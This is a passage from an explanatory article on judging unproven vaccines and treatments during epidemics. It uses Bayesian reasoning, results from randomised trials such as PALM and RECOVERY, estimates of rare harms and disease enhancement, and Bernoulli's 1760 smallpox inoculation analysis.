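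Animals in laboratory studies receive a known dose of virus at a known time, whereas patients arrive at different stages of illness, often late. *Divergence in virus-host protein interactomes across species* (2026) attributes the uneven success of carrying treatments over from animals to people partly to differences between species in how viral proteins interact with host proteins. A treatment's failure in animals is also informative. Hydroxychloroquine showed no benefit in small studies of infected animals and did not help hospital patients either.

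Uncontrolled use in people involves the right species and the right disease, but it doesn't directly show what would have happened without the product. For example, the apparent benefit of favipiravir, an antiviral drug, differed between studies of Ebola patients. *The number of cases, mortality and treatments of viral hemorrhagic fevers*, a systematic review, describes a study of past patients' records in which 44% died with favipiravir and 65% without it. In another study, in which every patient received the drug, 54% died, compared with an expected 55%. Patients who get a new drug may do better simply because they are younger, arrived earlier or had already lived long enough to receive it. A good animal challenge study is therefore often better evidence than uncontrolled use, unless the effect in people is enormous, such as most patients surviving a disease that used to kill nearly everyone.

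Early human studies may also measure the wrong thing. Some of the first hydroxychloroquine studies checked whether patients had cleared the virus by a certain day. Their results conflicted, and *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* notes that clearing the virus did not always match how patients were doing.

Some evidence suggests that weighing all this systematically helps. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* applied a scoring system for early evidence to 12 cases, six of them before the outcome was known. All the high-scoring products succeeded except one vaccine, CVnCoV, which failed partly because new variants had appeared. But 12 cases are very few, and one of the researchers had invented the score.

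### Combining the evidence with the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the product works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the product does not. Suppose the base rate gives a 20% chance that the product works, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the evidence is four times as likely if the product works as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance that it works.

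Suppose 20 of every 100 unproven products work, and good animal results appear for 80% of those 20 and for 20% of the other 80. Then 16 products that work and 16 that don't will have good animal results, so half of the products with good results work.

The final estimate also depends on the starting figure. The same evidence raises a 5% chance to 17%, but a 40% chance to 73%. So two people who agree completely about an animal study can still disagree about how likely the product is to work.

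People often overestimate the likelihood ratio because they ask only how well the result fits a product that works. For example, if three of the 21 monkeys in the ZMapp study had been going to die regardless of treatment, the probability that they would be exactly the three untreated ones was 1 in 1,330. That makes it nearly certain that ZMapp protected those monkeys. But the likelihood ratio for whether it works in people is not 1,330, because that ratio also depends on how often a drug that does nothing for people would still save monkeys. If half of such drugs would, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 even if every drug that works in people also saved monkeys.

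Selective reporting reduces the ratio further. When laboratories test hundreds of existing drugs against a new virus and announce only the ones that show activity, some of those will be useless drugs that showed activity by chance. A person who hears about one of these drugs should ask how many others the laboratory tested.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Binding and neutralisation usually occur together, so counting each as a factor of four would overstate the evidence and raise a 20% chance to 80%. If neutralisation adds only a factor of 1.5 once binding is known, the correct figure is 60%. Unfavourable evidence lowers the chance by the same method. If a useful drug would fail in animals 30% of the time and a useless one 90% of the time, a failure cuts a 20% chance to about 8%.

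### What happened when trials tested epidemic treatments

Two large trials provide a check on these estimates, because doctors had already been using several of the treatments before the results came in.

The PALM trial tested four Ebola drugs in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Doctors had first given the drugs under an emergency protocol with no control group, which the trial replaced four months after the authorities declared the outbreak, according to *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease*. In *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics* (2019), Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues randomly assigned 681 patients to the antiviral remdesivir or one of three antibody drugs (ZMapp, mAb114 or REGN-EB3). Everyone also received standard care. The researchers added REGN-EB3 later, so they compared it only with the ZMapp patients who enrolled from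 then on.

RECOVERY tested covid treatments at about 176 British hospital organisations. Researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care, either alone or with an added treatment, and counted deaths within 28 days. Horby, Mafham and colleagues reported on hydroxychloroquine, and Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) on dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group reported on blood plasma from people who had recovered from covid in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19* (2021).

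| Treatment | Trial | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAb114 | PALM | 61 of 174 (35%) | 84 of 169 (50%), on ZMapp |
| REGN-EB3 | PALM | 52 of 155 (34%) | 79 of 154 (51%), on ZMapp |
| Remdesivir | PALM | 93 of 175 (53%) | 84 of 169 (50%), on ZMapp |
| Hydroxychloroquine | RECOVERY | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%), usual care |
| Convalescent plasma | RECOVERY | 1,399 of 5,795 (24%) | 1,408 of 5,763 (24%), usual care |
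| Dexamethasone | RECOVERY | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%), usual care |

In PALM the difference was large enough for the safety board to recommend dropping ZMapp and remdesivir early. Every group in the trial received a drug, so the results cannot show whether those two helped. The earlier West African trial compared ZMapp with standard care but was too small to show whether it worked. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, which pools the randomised trials, still rates ZMapp's effect on deaths as very uncertain.

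Without randomisation, all four drugs might have looked successful. About 67% of patients across the outbreak died, according to *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection*. Compared with that figure, remdesivir would seem to have saved one in five of the patients who would otherwise have died. But the patients in the trial differed from the average patient, and they received fluids, oxygen monitoring and antibiotics in a well-equipped treatment centre.

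Hydroxychloroquine had a great deal of support before the RECOVERY trial. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* recounts that the FDA authorised emergency use in March 2020, and that 59% of one group of 1,376 covid patients admitted to hospital in New York that spring received the drug. In RECOVERY, slightly more patients died with the drug than without it. The difference could be chance, but the plausible effects ranged from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase, so a useful benefit is very unlikely. The FDA withdrew the authorisation in June. The RECOVERY result applies to patients in hospital. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* (2025) describes a test in people at home, which also found no sign of fewer admissions or deaths but had too few of either to be conclusive.

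Doctors had used convalescent plasma against influenza pneumonia a century before covid, and more than 100,000 Americans received it for covid outside trials. Researchers analysed the records of 3,082 of them and found that patients not on ventilators were less likely to die if the plasma they received contained more antibodies, as one would expect if the treatment worked. The RECOVERY trial then used only plasma that bound strongly to the virus's spike protein, a property that earlier work had linked to good neutralisation. It made no difference to deaths, even among patients who had no detectable antibodies of their own. So a product can pass both laboratory tests, and have encouraging records from thousands of patients, without helping the people who receive it. Antibodies can still help patients, as mAb114 and REGN-EB3 did, and plasma might have done better if given before infection or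 soon after it.

Dexamethasone had less support. Many treatment guidelines advised against steroids for covid, although Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases. After adjustment for age, the drug reduced the death rate by 17%. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with it and 41.4% without it. Among those who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with it and 14.0% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives such patients no reason to take the drug. Someone mildly ill who relied on the overall result would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The chance that a treatment works therefore has to be estimated from people at the same stage of the disease as the patient.

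Three of the six treatments in the table reduced deaths, but 50% would be an unreliable base rate because six is a tiny sample and researchers chose treatments they thought promising. The trials do show that expert enthusiasm predicted poorly which treatments would work. For a drug with laboratory evidence, a plausible mechanism and hopeful doctors, but no controlled results, a starting estimate between 10% and 25% is easier to defend than one above 50%.

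The trials also show that e, the efficacy if the product works, can be much lower than the 80% used in the invented examples, which is reasonable for a good vaccine. Compared with ZMapp, the successful treatments mAb114 and REGN-EB3 cut deaths by 29% and 35%. The reduction was larger for patients who arrived with little virus in their blood. NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019) reports that 10% of those patients died with mAb114 and 25% with ZMapp, while among patients with a lot of virus the figures were 70% and 85%. Someone who assumes that a treatment that works is a cure will set e too high and overstate the benefit, even if their estimate of s is right.

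### How much the estimate matters

The benefit of accepting is proportional to s, the chance that the vaccine or treatment works, so if s falls from 30% to 10%, the benefit falls by two thirds. Whether that changes the decision depends on how much the benefit exceeded the harm before the fall.

An Ebola patient is already infected, so q is 1. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of dying, and a new drug has a 10% chance of working and would prevent 30% of deaths if it did. The drug's expected benefit is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, which lowers the patient's chance of dying by 1.5 percentage points. Accepting the drug is worthwhile if it kills fewer than about one patient in 67. A drug that probably won't work can therefore be a good choice if there is reason to think its harm is below that limit.

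For a covid patient in hospital with a 25% chance of dying, a drug with the same 10% chance of working and an efficacy of 20% lowers the expected risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, so it is worth taking only if it kills fewer than one patient in 200. If the excess deaths in the hydroxychloroquine group were a real effect of the drug, it killed about one patient in 50. A drug that harmful would need a 40% chance of working to be worth taking, and the evidence for hydroxychloroquine never supported a figure that high.

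The nurse in the high-risk example could accept a product with a chance of working as low as 0.1%, assuming that it killed only one recipient in 10,000. For most untested remedies, nobody knows the risk of death, and if it were one in 1,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%. The nurse would therefore need good evidence that a herbal remedy's risk of harm is even lower than its chance of working, even though it is hard to be sure that the remedy has less than a 0.1% chance of stopping a virus. Taking a remedy with almost no chance of working can also keep the nurse out of a trial of something better.

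## Estimating harms that nobody has yet observed

In the invented examples, the product had a known risk of killing one recipient in 10,000. With a real unproven product, the person deciding more often has to estimate H, the expected harm, from the fact that nobody has died so far. How low that estimate can be depends on how many people have taken the product, how long researchers watched them, and what similar products have done.

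### What a clean record proves

If n people have taken a product and none has died, the death rate is unlikely to be above 3/n. If the product kills a share r of the people who take it, the chance that all n survive is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n and is lower still at higher death rates. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

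The limits are looser than most people expect. If no one dies, a phase 1 trial with 50 healthy volunteers rules out only death rates above 6%, and a phase 3 trial with 15,000 vaccinated people rules out rates above one in 5,000. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 harm takes about 30,000 people, and a trial with 3,000 recipients would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no cases of it. For the healthy adult in the low-risk example, whose break-even harm was one death in 42,000, it would take about 125,000 recipients with no such deaths.

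Even these figures assume that doctors would recognise each case as caused by the product. That is reasonable for a severe allergic reaction within minutes of an injection, but strokes and heart attacks also happen to people who took nothing, so detecting an increase requires a control group. De Sá, Machado and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults* that 46 of 3,082 people given Ixchiq in its main trial had a serious adverse event (1.5%), compared with 8 of 1,033 given a placebo (0.8%). The trial's investigators attributed only two of the 46 cases to the vaccine. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, or the vaccine could have caused serious harm to several people in every thousand.

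The people in the trial also have to resemble the person deciding. Only 346 of the trial participants given Ixchiq were 65 or older, so even if none of them had been harmed, the trial would have excluded only rates of harm above one in 115 for that age group. Researchers who follow 30,000 people for a month will also miss any harm that takes six months to appear.

### From a limit to an estimate

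3/n is an upper limit, but the acceptance rule requires an average. One way to get an average is Laplace's rule of succession. After x events in n people, it estimates the chance of an event in the next person as (x + 1) / (n + 2), or 1 / (n + 2) if there have been none.

Choosing between the limit and the estimate can change the decision. After 100 recipients without a death, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the risk of death, while the rule of succession gives an estimate of about 1%. The nurse in the high-risk example should accept any product that kills fewer than 2.9% of recipients, so the nurse would refuse this product if H were the limit and accept it if H were the estimate.

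But the rule of succession is far too pessimistic about rare harms. It assumes that, before anyone took the product, every death rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. That implies an expected death rate of 50%, which nobody believes of a new vaccine. It is better to start from the record of similar products, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show how in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

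Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. They took the old rate as their starting average for the new dye and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was less than five times the old one. Those two judgements are equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients who had no reaction makes 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, or about one in 4,600. The rule of succession would give one in 169, and the rule of three an upper limit of one in 56.

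Deciding how much weight to give the old record again takes judgement. Here it counted only as much as data from 28 patients, because the new dye might have been quite different from the old one.

Using the upper limit as a precaution can make a real danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average put it at 5.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against comparing treatments by using the upper limit for one and an ordinary estimate for another, because the two figures are not equivalent measures.

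### The average harm and the spread around it

With a new product, the doubt is often about which of two situations is the real one. The product is probably about as safe as its relatives, but it may have a serious defect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it kills one recipient in a million and a 10% chance that it kills one in 1,000. The average is:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009

That is about one death in 9,900 recipients, and the unlikely scenario accounts for 99% of that risk. Using only the most probable rate, one in a million, would understate the expected harm a hundredfold. Most of the effort in estimating H should therefore go into the unlikely scenario. Changing the safe rate from one in a million to one in ten million barely affects H, but halving the chance of a defect almost halves it.

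The healthy adult, who can tolerate 24 deaths per million, should refuse this product. Accepting would be reasonable only if the chance of the bad scenario were below about 2.3%. The nurse can tolerate 28,800 deaths per million and should accept even if the bad scenario were certain.

For one person making one choice, only the average risk matters, provided losses are counted in proportion to their size. A product known to kill one in 9,900 recipients gives that person the same chance of dying as this uncertain one, though it may feel safer because the odds are known.

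A group that shares the same unknown is in a different position. If N people take the product, the average death rate is a, and the variance of the unknown rate is V, then the variance of the number of deaths is:

N × a × (1 − a) + N × (N − 1) × V

For a single recipient, N − 1 is zero, so the second term is zero and the spread has no effect. For a million recipients, the second term dominates. The expected number of deaths is about 101 whether or not the rate is known. With a known rate, the total would probably fall between 80 and 120. With the uncertain product, there is a 90% chance of about one death and a 10% chance of about 1,000. A health authority can reasonably care about that difference even though each recipient's risk is the same in both cases.

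The spread of possible death rates also matters when there is a chance to learn. If 3,000 other people take the uncertain product first, there is only a 5% chance that none of them dies in the bad scenario. If none does die, the chance of the bad scenario falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected harm falls from 101 deaths per million to 6.5. The healthy adult would then accept the product instead of refusing it. If everyone had known from the start that the rate was 101 per million, the absence of deaths would not have changed the estimate. A wide spread is therefore a reason to consider waiting. It can also matter to people who are averse to risk or to unknown odds, because they use a different decision rule from the one here.

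### Rare harms that emerged in use

The table shows how large such harms have been for four vaccines and how long they took to find. All four harms come from the vaccine itself, whether or not the recipient is ever exposed to the infection. The fourth column shows the result of applying the rule of three to the extra risk.

| Vaccine | Harm | Extra risk | Recipients needed for a 95% chance of one case | Time from first use to warning |
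|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Under 3 months |
| Pandemrix, 2009 | Narcolepsy | 1 in 16,000 (ages 4 to 19, Finland) | 48,000 of that age | About 10 months |
| AstraZeneca covid, 2021 | Clots with low platelets | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 2 months |
| Ixchiq, 2024 | Serious events, mostly of the brain or heart | 1 in 1,220 (ages 65 and over, US reports) | 3,650 of that age | About a year |

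The most common of these harms took the longest to find because so few people had taken the vaccine. The United States vaccinated over 40 million people against swine flu in under three months, whereas Americans bought about 14,000 doses of Ixchiq in all of 2024. An unproven product with a few hundred users could cause a much worse harm than any in the table without anyone noticing.

In 1976, some people vaccinated against swine flu developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis. The syndrome always occurs at a low rate, and doctors had already linked it to more than 50 kinds of preceding event, including being struck by lightning. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, epidemiologists therefore had to decide whether vaccinated people had more cases than expected, and whether any excess came only from looking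 harder for cases. Most concluded that the excess was real. By December no swine flu was spreading, and the government stopped the programme. According to the same paper, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk if the virus had been spreading. Under the acceptance rule, q had turned out to be close to zero, so even a very small H was too much.

*Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the estimate of one extra case per 100,000, and reports that later findings for flu vaccines range from no proven link to one case per million. The rate of a harm can therefore differ at least tenfold between vaccines of the same kind, so an estimate based on similar products should allow for one that is much worse than the rest.

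Europeans received the vaccine Pandemrix during the 2009 flu pandemic. In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. The reports came months after vaccination partly because narcolepsy can take months to develop and longer to diagnose. Finnish researchers then compared vaccination records with medical records to estimate the extra risk. Almost all the affected children carried a gene variant that roughly a quarter of Europeans have.

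AstraZeneca's covid vaccine can cause a rare disorder that combines blood clots with a low platelet count. A later European estimate put the risk at one in 100,000. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials behind its British authorisation, so at that rate the chance of seeing even one case was about one in nine. Several European countries reported cases in March 2021, and hospital doctors recognised the unusual combination of symptoms. By the end of that month Britain had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after 20 million doses. That is about four per million, less than half the later European estimate. Early counts of a new harm are often too low because doctors have only just begun to look for it.

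The British regulator then presented a comparison by age, prepared by the Winton Centre at Cambridge University. At the infection rate of that spring, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clotting cases. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clotting cases. At a much higher infection rate, it would prevent 6.9 admissions among people in their twenties and still cause 1.1 clotting cases. On 7 April Britain advised offering healthy people under 30 a different vaccine, and a month later it extended the advice to people under 40. The comparison was between vaccination and no vaccination, so it understated the case for switching to a different vaccine.

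Regulators licensed the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq based on the antibodies it produced. Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, describe how the harm emerged through the voluntary American reporting system. Six people vaccinated in 2024 had serious events, including three cases of brain dysfunction and one of meningitis. All six were men over 64, and their symptoms began three to five days after vaccination. Such reports cannot prove that the vaccine was the cause, but one patient had antibodies to the virus in his spinal fluid, and doctors on the French island of La Réunion later found the vaccine strain itself in the spinal fluid of an 84-year-old man who died.

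De Sá and colleagues calculate that, at the American rate, there was only a 25% chance of even one such event among the main trial's 346 older participants. The trial recorded one related case, a heart rhythm disturbance in a 66-year-old man, but one case is too few to show a pattern. Worldwide, the reported rate was about seven times as high in people aged 65 and over as in younger adults, although the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17.

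The risk may also be concentrated in a few people. All three encephalitis patients studied on La Réunion had antibodies that disable interferon, one of the body's early defences against viruses. About 0.2% of adults under 70 have such antibodies, and 3.4% of those aged 80 or over. Three patients are too few to be sure, but if the finding holds, most recipients face much less danger than the average rate implies, and a few face much more. Someone who cannot be tested for the antibodies still has to use the average for their age and health.

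Regulators now disagree about Ixchiq. The FDA suspended the American licence in August 2025, then revoked it at the request of the manufacturer, Valneva, in a letter of January 2026 (*Biologics License Voluntary Revocation*). In the same letter, it released the company from a planned trial that would have looked for severe reactions in at least 10,000 recipients. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), first limited the vaccine to adults under 60 without conditions such as diabetes or heart disease, then withdrew the authorisation in October (JCVI, *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers*, 2026). Valneva (2026) attributes the British withdrawal to a new assessment of benefits and risks for travellers, based on safety data that were already known.

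Ixchiq remains authorised in the European Union, Canada and Brazil. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) permits it only for people aged 12 or over who are at significant risk of infection, and notes that older people are also in most danger from the disease. Brazil limits it to adults aged 18 to 59 who are at increased risk of exposure. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in q, because a British tourist is much less likely to catch chikungunya than someone living through an outbreak.

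### Disease enhancement

A higher infection risk makes the harms in the table easier to accept, but it doesn't do the same for disease enhancement. Enhancement harms only people who become infected, so the expected harm from it grows with q, just as the benefit does.

To include it in the acceptance rule, let d be the chance that the product causes enhancement, and m the extra loss this adds to an infection, as a multiple of L. If enhancement doubles the chance of death, m is 1. The rule becomes:

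q × L × (s × e − d × m) > H + C

Here H covers only the harms that do not depend on infection. If d × m is larger than s × e, the left side is negative at every level of infection risk q, and a higher q makes accepting worse. In the invented examples, s × e is 0.24. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the product quadruples the risk of death from the disease, so that d × m is 0.3. For the healthy adult, enhancement would then cause 6 more deaths per million than protection prevents. If the infection risk rises from 5% to 50%, the difference grows to 60 deaths per million.

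Enhancement can raise the risk of death by a smaller proportion when the disease is already very deadly. The nurse's chance of dying if infected is 40%, and since no product can raise it above 100%, m cannot exceed 1.5. Enhancement would therefore need a probability of at least 16% to cancel the benefit. The healthy adult's chance of dying if infected is only 0.2%, so it could rise many times over, and a much smaller probability of enhancement would then cancel the benefit.

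The best-known case is a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe lung infection in infants. American researchers tested it in the mid-1960s, having inactivated the virus with formalin, the method used for the successful polio vaccine. *Preventing RSV Infection in Children* reports that 20 of 31 vaccinated infants later caught RSV, 16 of those 20 went to hospital, and two died. In the control group, about 5% needed hospital care. The vaccinated children had tolerated the injections well and produced antibodies, so the harm became visible only when RSV spread among them.

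Dillard, Saldivar and colleagues (2026) caution in *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease* that the two deaths cannot be attributed to the vaccine with certainty, since RSV also kills unvaccinated infants and both children had bacteria in their lungs. The rise in hospital admissions, from 5% to 80%, is harder to dismiss. If a product with an s × e of 0.24 could multiply the loss from infection by the same factor of 16, a 1.6% chance of enhancement would cancel its whole benefit.

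The researchers had given the vaccine to animals but never exposed them to the virus. Later studies that did expose vaccinated animals to it found enhanced disease in several species. Animal challenge studies therefore provide valuable evidence about harm as well as benefit, although they can miss enhancement. *Vaccine-enhanced disease* (Jamrozik, Heriot and colleagues, 2021) describes an experimental vaccine against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that had shown no such problem in mice or in early human trials. In a later trial in surgical patients, 26% of the vaccinated patients who caught the infection died, compared with 4% of those infected in the other group. Another vaccine with very similar early results caused no enhancement.

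Enhancement can also appear long after a vaccine seems to have worked. An inactivated measles vaccine given to American children in the 1960s was 81% effective in the first three months and 65% effective after 13 months. As the protection faded, some vaccinated children who were exposed to the virus developed an unusual, severe form of measles. More than 1.8 million people had received the vaccine by the time doctors characterised the problem. The authorities withdrew it in 1967. So the infection risk that multiplies d × m must cover the whole period in which enhancement could occur, which may be much longer than the window. A proven vaccine given later may shorten that period. Dillard and colleagues report that children given the inactivated vaccine did not develop the severe form once they had also received the live one.

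Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine, protected some people and endangered others. A second dengue infection is usually the most dangerous, and in someone who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection. Vaccinated people in the trials had 60% fewer cases of dengue overall. But in Asian trial results published in 2015, vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 were more than seven times as likely as the control group to go to hospital with dengue. WHO's advisers recommended the vaccine for children aged 9 and over in places where most people had already had dengue, and the Philippines vaccinated over 800,000 children. In November 2017 the manufacturer confirmed that previous infection, not only age, determined who was at risk.

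The reanalysis of the dengue vaccine covered children aged 2 to 16 over five years. Among children who had never had dengue, 3.06% of the vaccinated and 1.87% of the unvaccinated went to hospital with it. Among those who had, the figures were 0.75% and 2.47%. Vaccination therefore raised the risk by 1.19 percentage points in children who had never had dengue and lowered it by 1.72 points in those who had. For a child whose history is unknown, vaccination reduces the expected risk if the chance of a past infection is above 1.19 / (1.19 + 1.72), or 41%. A blood test for past infection would be a better guide than this average, but Jamrozik and colleagues note that no affordable test was suitable for routine use.

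Convincing cases of enhancement are rare: Jamrozik and colleagues count vaccines against four human pathogens in six decades, namely measles, RSV, *S. aureus* and dengue. The last two cases date from the 2010s, a period covered by Lo and colleagues' databases, which start in 2000 and followed 2,129 vaccine programmes from phase 1. Two cases among those programmes suggest a starting value for d of about one in 1,000. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the programmes ended before enough vaccinated people had been exposed to the infection for anyone to notice enhancement.

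The starting value should also rise if a vaccine produces plenty of antibodies that bind to the virus but few that neutralise it. Dillard and colleagues attribute enhancement to the combination of an immune response too weak to stop the infection and an immune memory that damages tissue when the virus arrives. Vaccines that produce lasting neutralising antibodies generally do not cause enhancement. Evidence that lowers s will therefore often raise d.

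Researchers who know which danger to look for can act on very few cases. *Safety and Immunogenicity of an mRNA-Based RSV Vaccine* (2024) describes a trial of two mRNA vaccines for young children, which was paused after two cases of severe RSV illness among vaccinated infants. By October 2024, 5 of 40 vaccinated infants at one dose level had become severely ill, compared with 1 of 20 given a placebo. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, and the FDA said that December that the cause had not been established.

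### Faults in making and giving the product

A trial's safety record covers the batches its researchers used, which trained staff prepared and gave. A later batch may be contaminated, too strong or wrongly mixed, even if the vaccine or treatment is well designed, so H should include these risks too.

In 1930, about 250 infants in the German city of Lübeck received BCG vaccine that a laboratory had contaminated with the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and 72 of them died of the disease. In 1955, after a large trial had found the polio vaccine safe, the American company Cutter released batches that still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. In Samoa in 2018, two infants died after nurses mixed measles vaccine powder with a muscle relaxant instead of water.

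Few batches have a fault of this kind, but one that does can be very dangerous for everyone who receives it. If a contaminated batch killed as many recipients as the one in Lübeck, about 29%, a one-in-2,900 chance of contamination would add 100 deaths per million to H, which equals the whole harm assumed in the invented examples. Manufacturers reduce the risk by testing each batch before release, so the estimated chance of a fault should be higher for a product that nobody tests this way. Each family member's expected harm is the same whether the family uses one batch or several, but sharing a batch makes it more likely that all of them will be hurt.

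Dosing errors can also affect the benefit. In AstraZeneca's British covid trial, differences in how laboratories measured the vaccine's concentration led researchers to give some participants half the intended first dose. Nobody was harmed, but the error complicated the estimate of efficacy for months. Since professionals backed by a manufacturer can get the dose wrong, someone preparing a product alone should lower e as well as raise H.

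## How much weight to give a small chance of serious harm

The acceptance rule counts a one-in-1,000 chance of death as a thousandth of a death. Many people feel that a small chance of disaster deserves more weight than that, particularly if they would bring it on themselves. Two mathematicians argued about this in the 1760s when discussing a procedure that protected people from smallpox but killed some who underwent it.

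### Smallpox inoculation

Inoculation meant putting material from a smallpox patient's sores under a healthy person's skin. It caused smallpox, usually a mild case, and people who recovered were immune for life. Vaccination, which uses a different and much safer virus, came only at the end of the eighteenth century.

Zabdiel Boylston, Boston's main inoculator during the 1721 smallpox epidemic, later published the results. The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports that 844 of 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally died (14.7%), compared with 6 of 282 inoculated people (2.1%). James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, gathered reports from all over England and found similar death rates of 12.9% among 22,151 natural cases and 2.1% among 624 inoculated people. A Yorkshire doctor had earlier reported no deaths in about 60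 inoculations. By the rule of three, his record excluded only death rates above 5%, so it was consistent with the 2% found later.

Opponents complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, which would have made inoculation look safer than it was. The criticism is fair, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in death rates. The comparison also leaves out the chance of catching smallpox, because everyone who was inoculated got it and some of the others never would have. At Boston's death rates, inoculation lowered the risk of death for anyone who otherwise had more than a 14.5% chance of ever catching smallpox.

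### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated how much longer people would live without smallpox. His memoir is available in English, with a modern commentary, as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He assumed that, at every age, one in eight of the people who had not yet had smallpox caught it each year, and one in eight of those who caught it died. He also assumed that survivors never caught it again. He took the total number of people alive at each age from a table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled from records in Breslau.

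Nobody had counted how many people of each age had so far escaped smallpox, so Bernoulli had to derive it. Let x be age in years and w the share of living people of that age who have not had the disease. Infection lowers w by w/8 a year. Other diseases kill people who have had smallpox and people who have not at the same rate, so they leave w unchanged. Smallpox itself kills w/64 of the population each year, and this raises w slightly by shrinking the total. Together these give:

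dw/dx = −(w/8) × (1 − w/8)

Since nobody has had smallpox at birth, w starts at 1, and the solution is:

w = 8 / (7 × exp(x/8) + 1)

This formula implies that 57% of five-year-olds and 17% of fifteen-year-olds had not yet had smallpox. Multiplying w by the number of people alive gives the number still at risk, and one in 64 of those died of smallpox each year. Bernoulli then calculated how many people would have been alive at each age without those deaths. Of 1,300 newborns, 565 reached the age of 25, and 644 would have reached it if nobody had died of smallpox. Life expectancy at birth would have risen from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

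These figures also give a break-even value for the risk of inoculation. The lives of 1,300 newborns add up to 34,605 years with smallpox and 38,706 years without it. If inoculation at birth kills a share k of babies and fully protects the rest, the two totals are equal when:

38,706 × (1 − k) = 34,605

This gives k = 0.106, so judged only by average lifespan, inoculating newborns is worthwhile even if it kills up to 10.6% of them. Bernoulli thought one death in 200 was the worst anyone could reasonably expect. That risk would reduce the gain of just over three years by less than two months.

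The break-even value of 10.6% is higher than the share of newborns that smallpox killed, which was about 100 in 1,300, or 7.7%. This is because most of the children who died of smallpox had already survived their first year, and without the disease they would have lived about 41 more years on average, compared with about 30 for a newborn. If every death counts equally, regardless of age, the break-even value is 7.7%.

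The assumption of constant rates was wrong. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, use records from The Hague and Verona to show that the infection rate peaked at around age 7 and that the disease was least deadly at around 15. The overall fatality rate affects the break-even value more than these differences by age do. A doctor in Basel told Bernoulli that scarcely one in twenty patients was dying in that year's epidemic. At that rate, the break-even value is about 4% by a formula that Dietz and Heesterbeek derive, which is still eight times the risk Bernoulli assumed.

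### D'Alembert's objection

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert favoured inoculation but criticised the calculation before the Academy of Sciences in Paris in November 1760. He imagined a man of 30 who could expect to live another 30 years, or 34 if inoculated. The man would run a one-in-200 risk of dying within a month, in the prime of life, in exchange for four extra years after the age of 60. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), d'Alembert added that the gain should be discounted because it was distant and would come with the infirmities of old age, but that nobody knew by how much.

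This argument treats the average gain in lifespan as if each person received it. Most inoculated people gained no time at all, because they would have escaped smallpox or survived it. A few gained decades, starting from the day when smallpox would have killed them. In Bernoulli's model, someone who has not had smallpox has a one-in-64 chance of dying from it each year, so just under four months of that risk equals the risk from inoculation. D'Alembert rightly doubted that the yearly risk was the same at all ages, and it may have been lower for a man of 30. But even if his yearly risk was ten times lower, it would have added up to the risk from inoculation in about three years.

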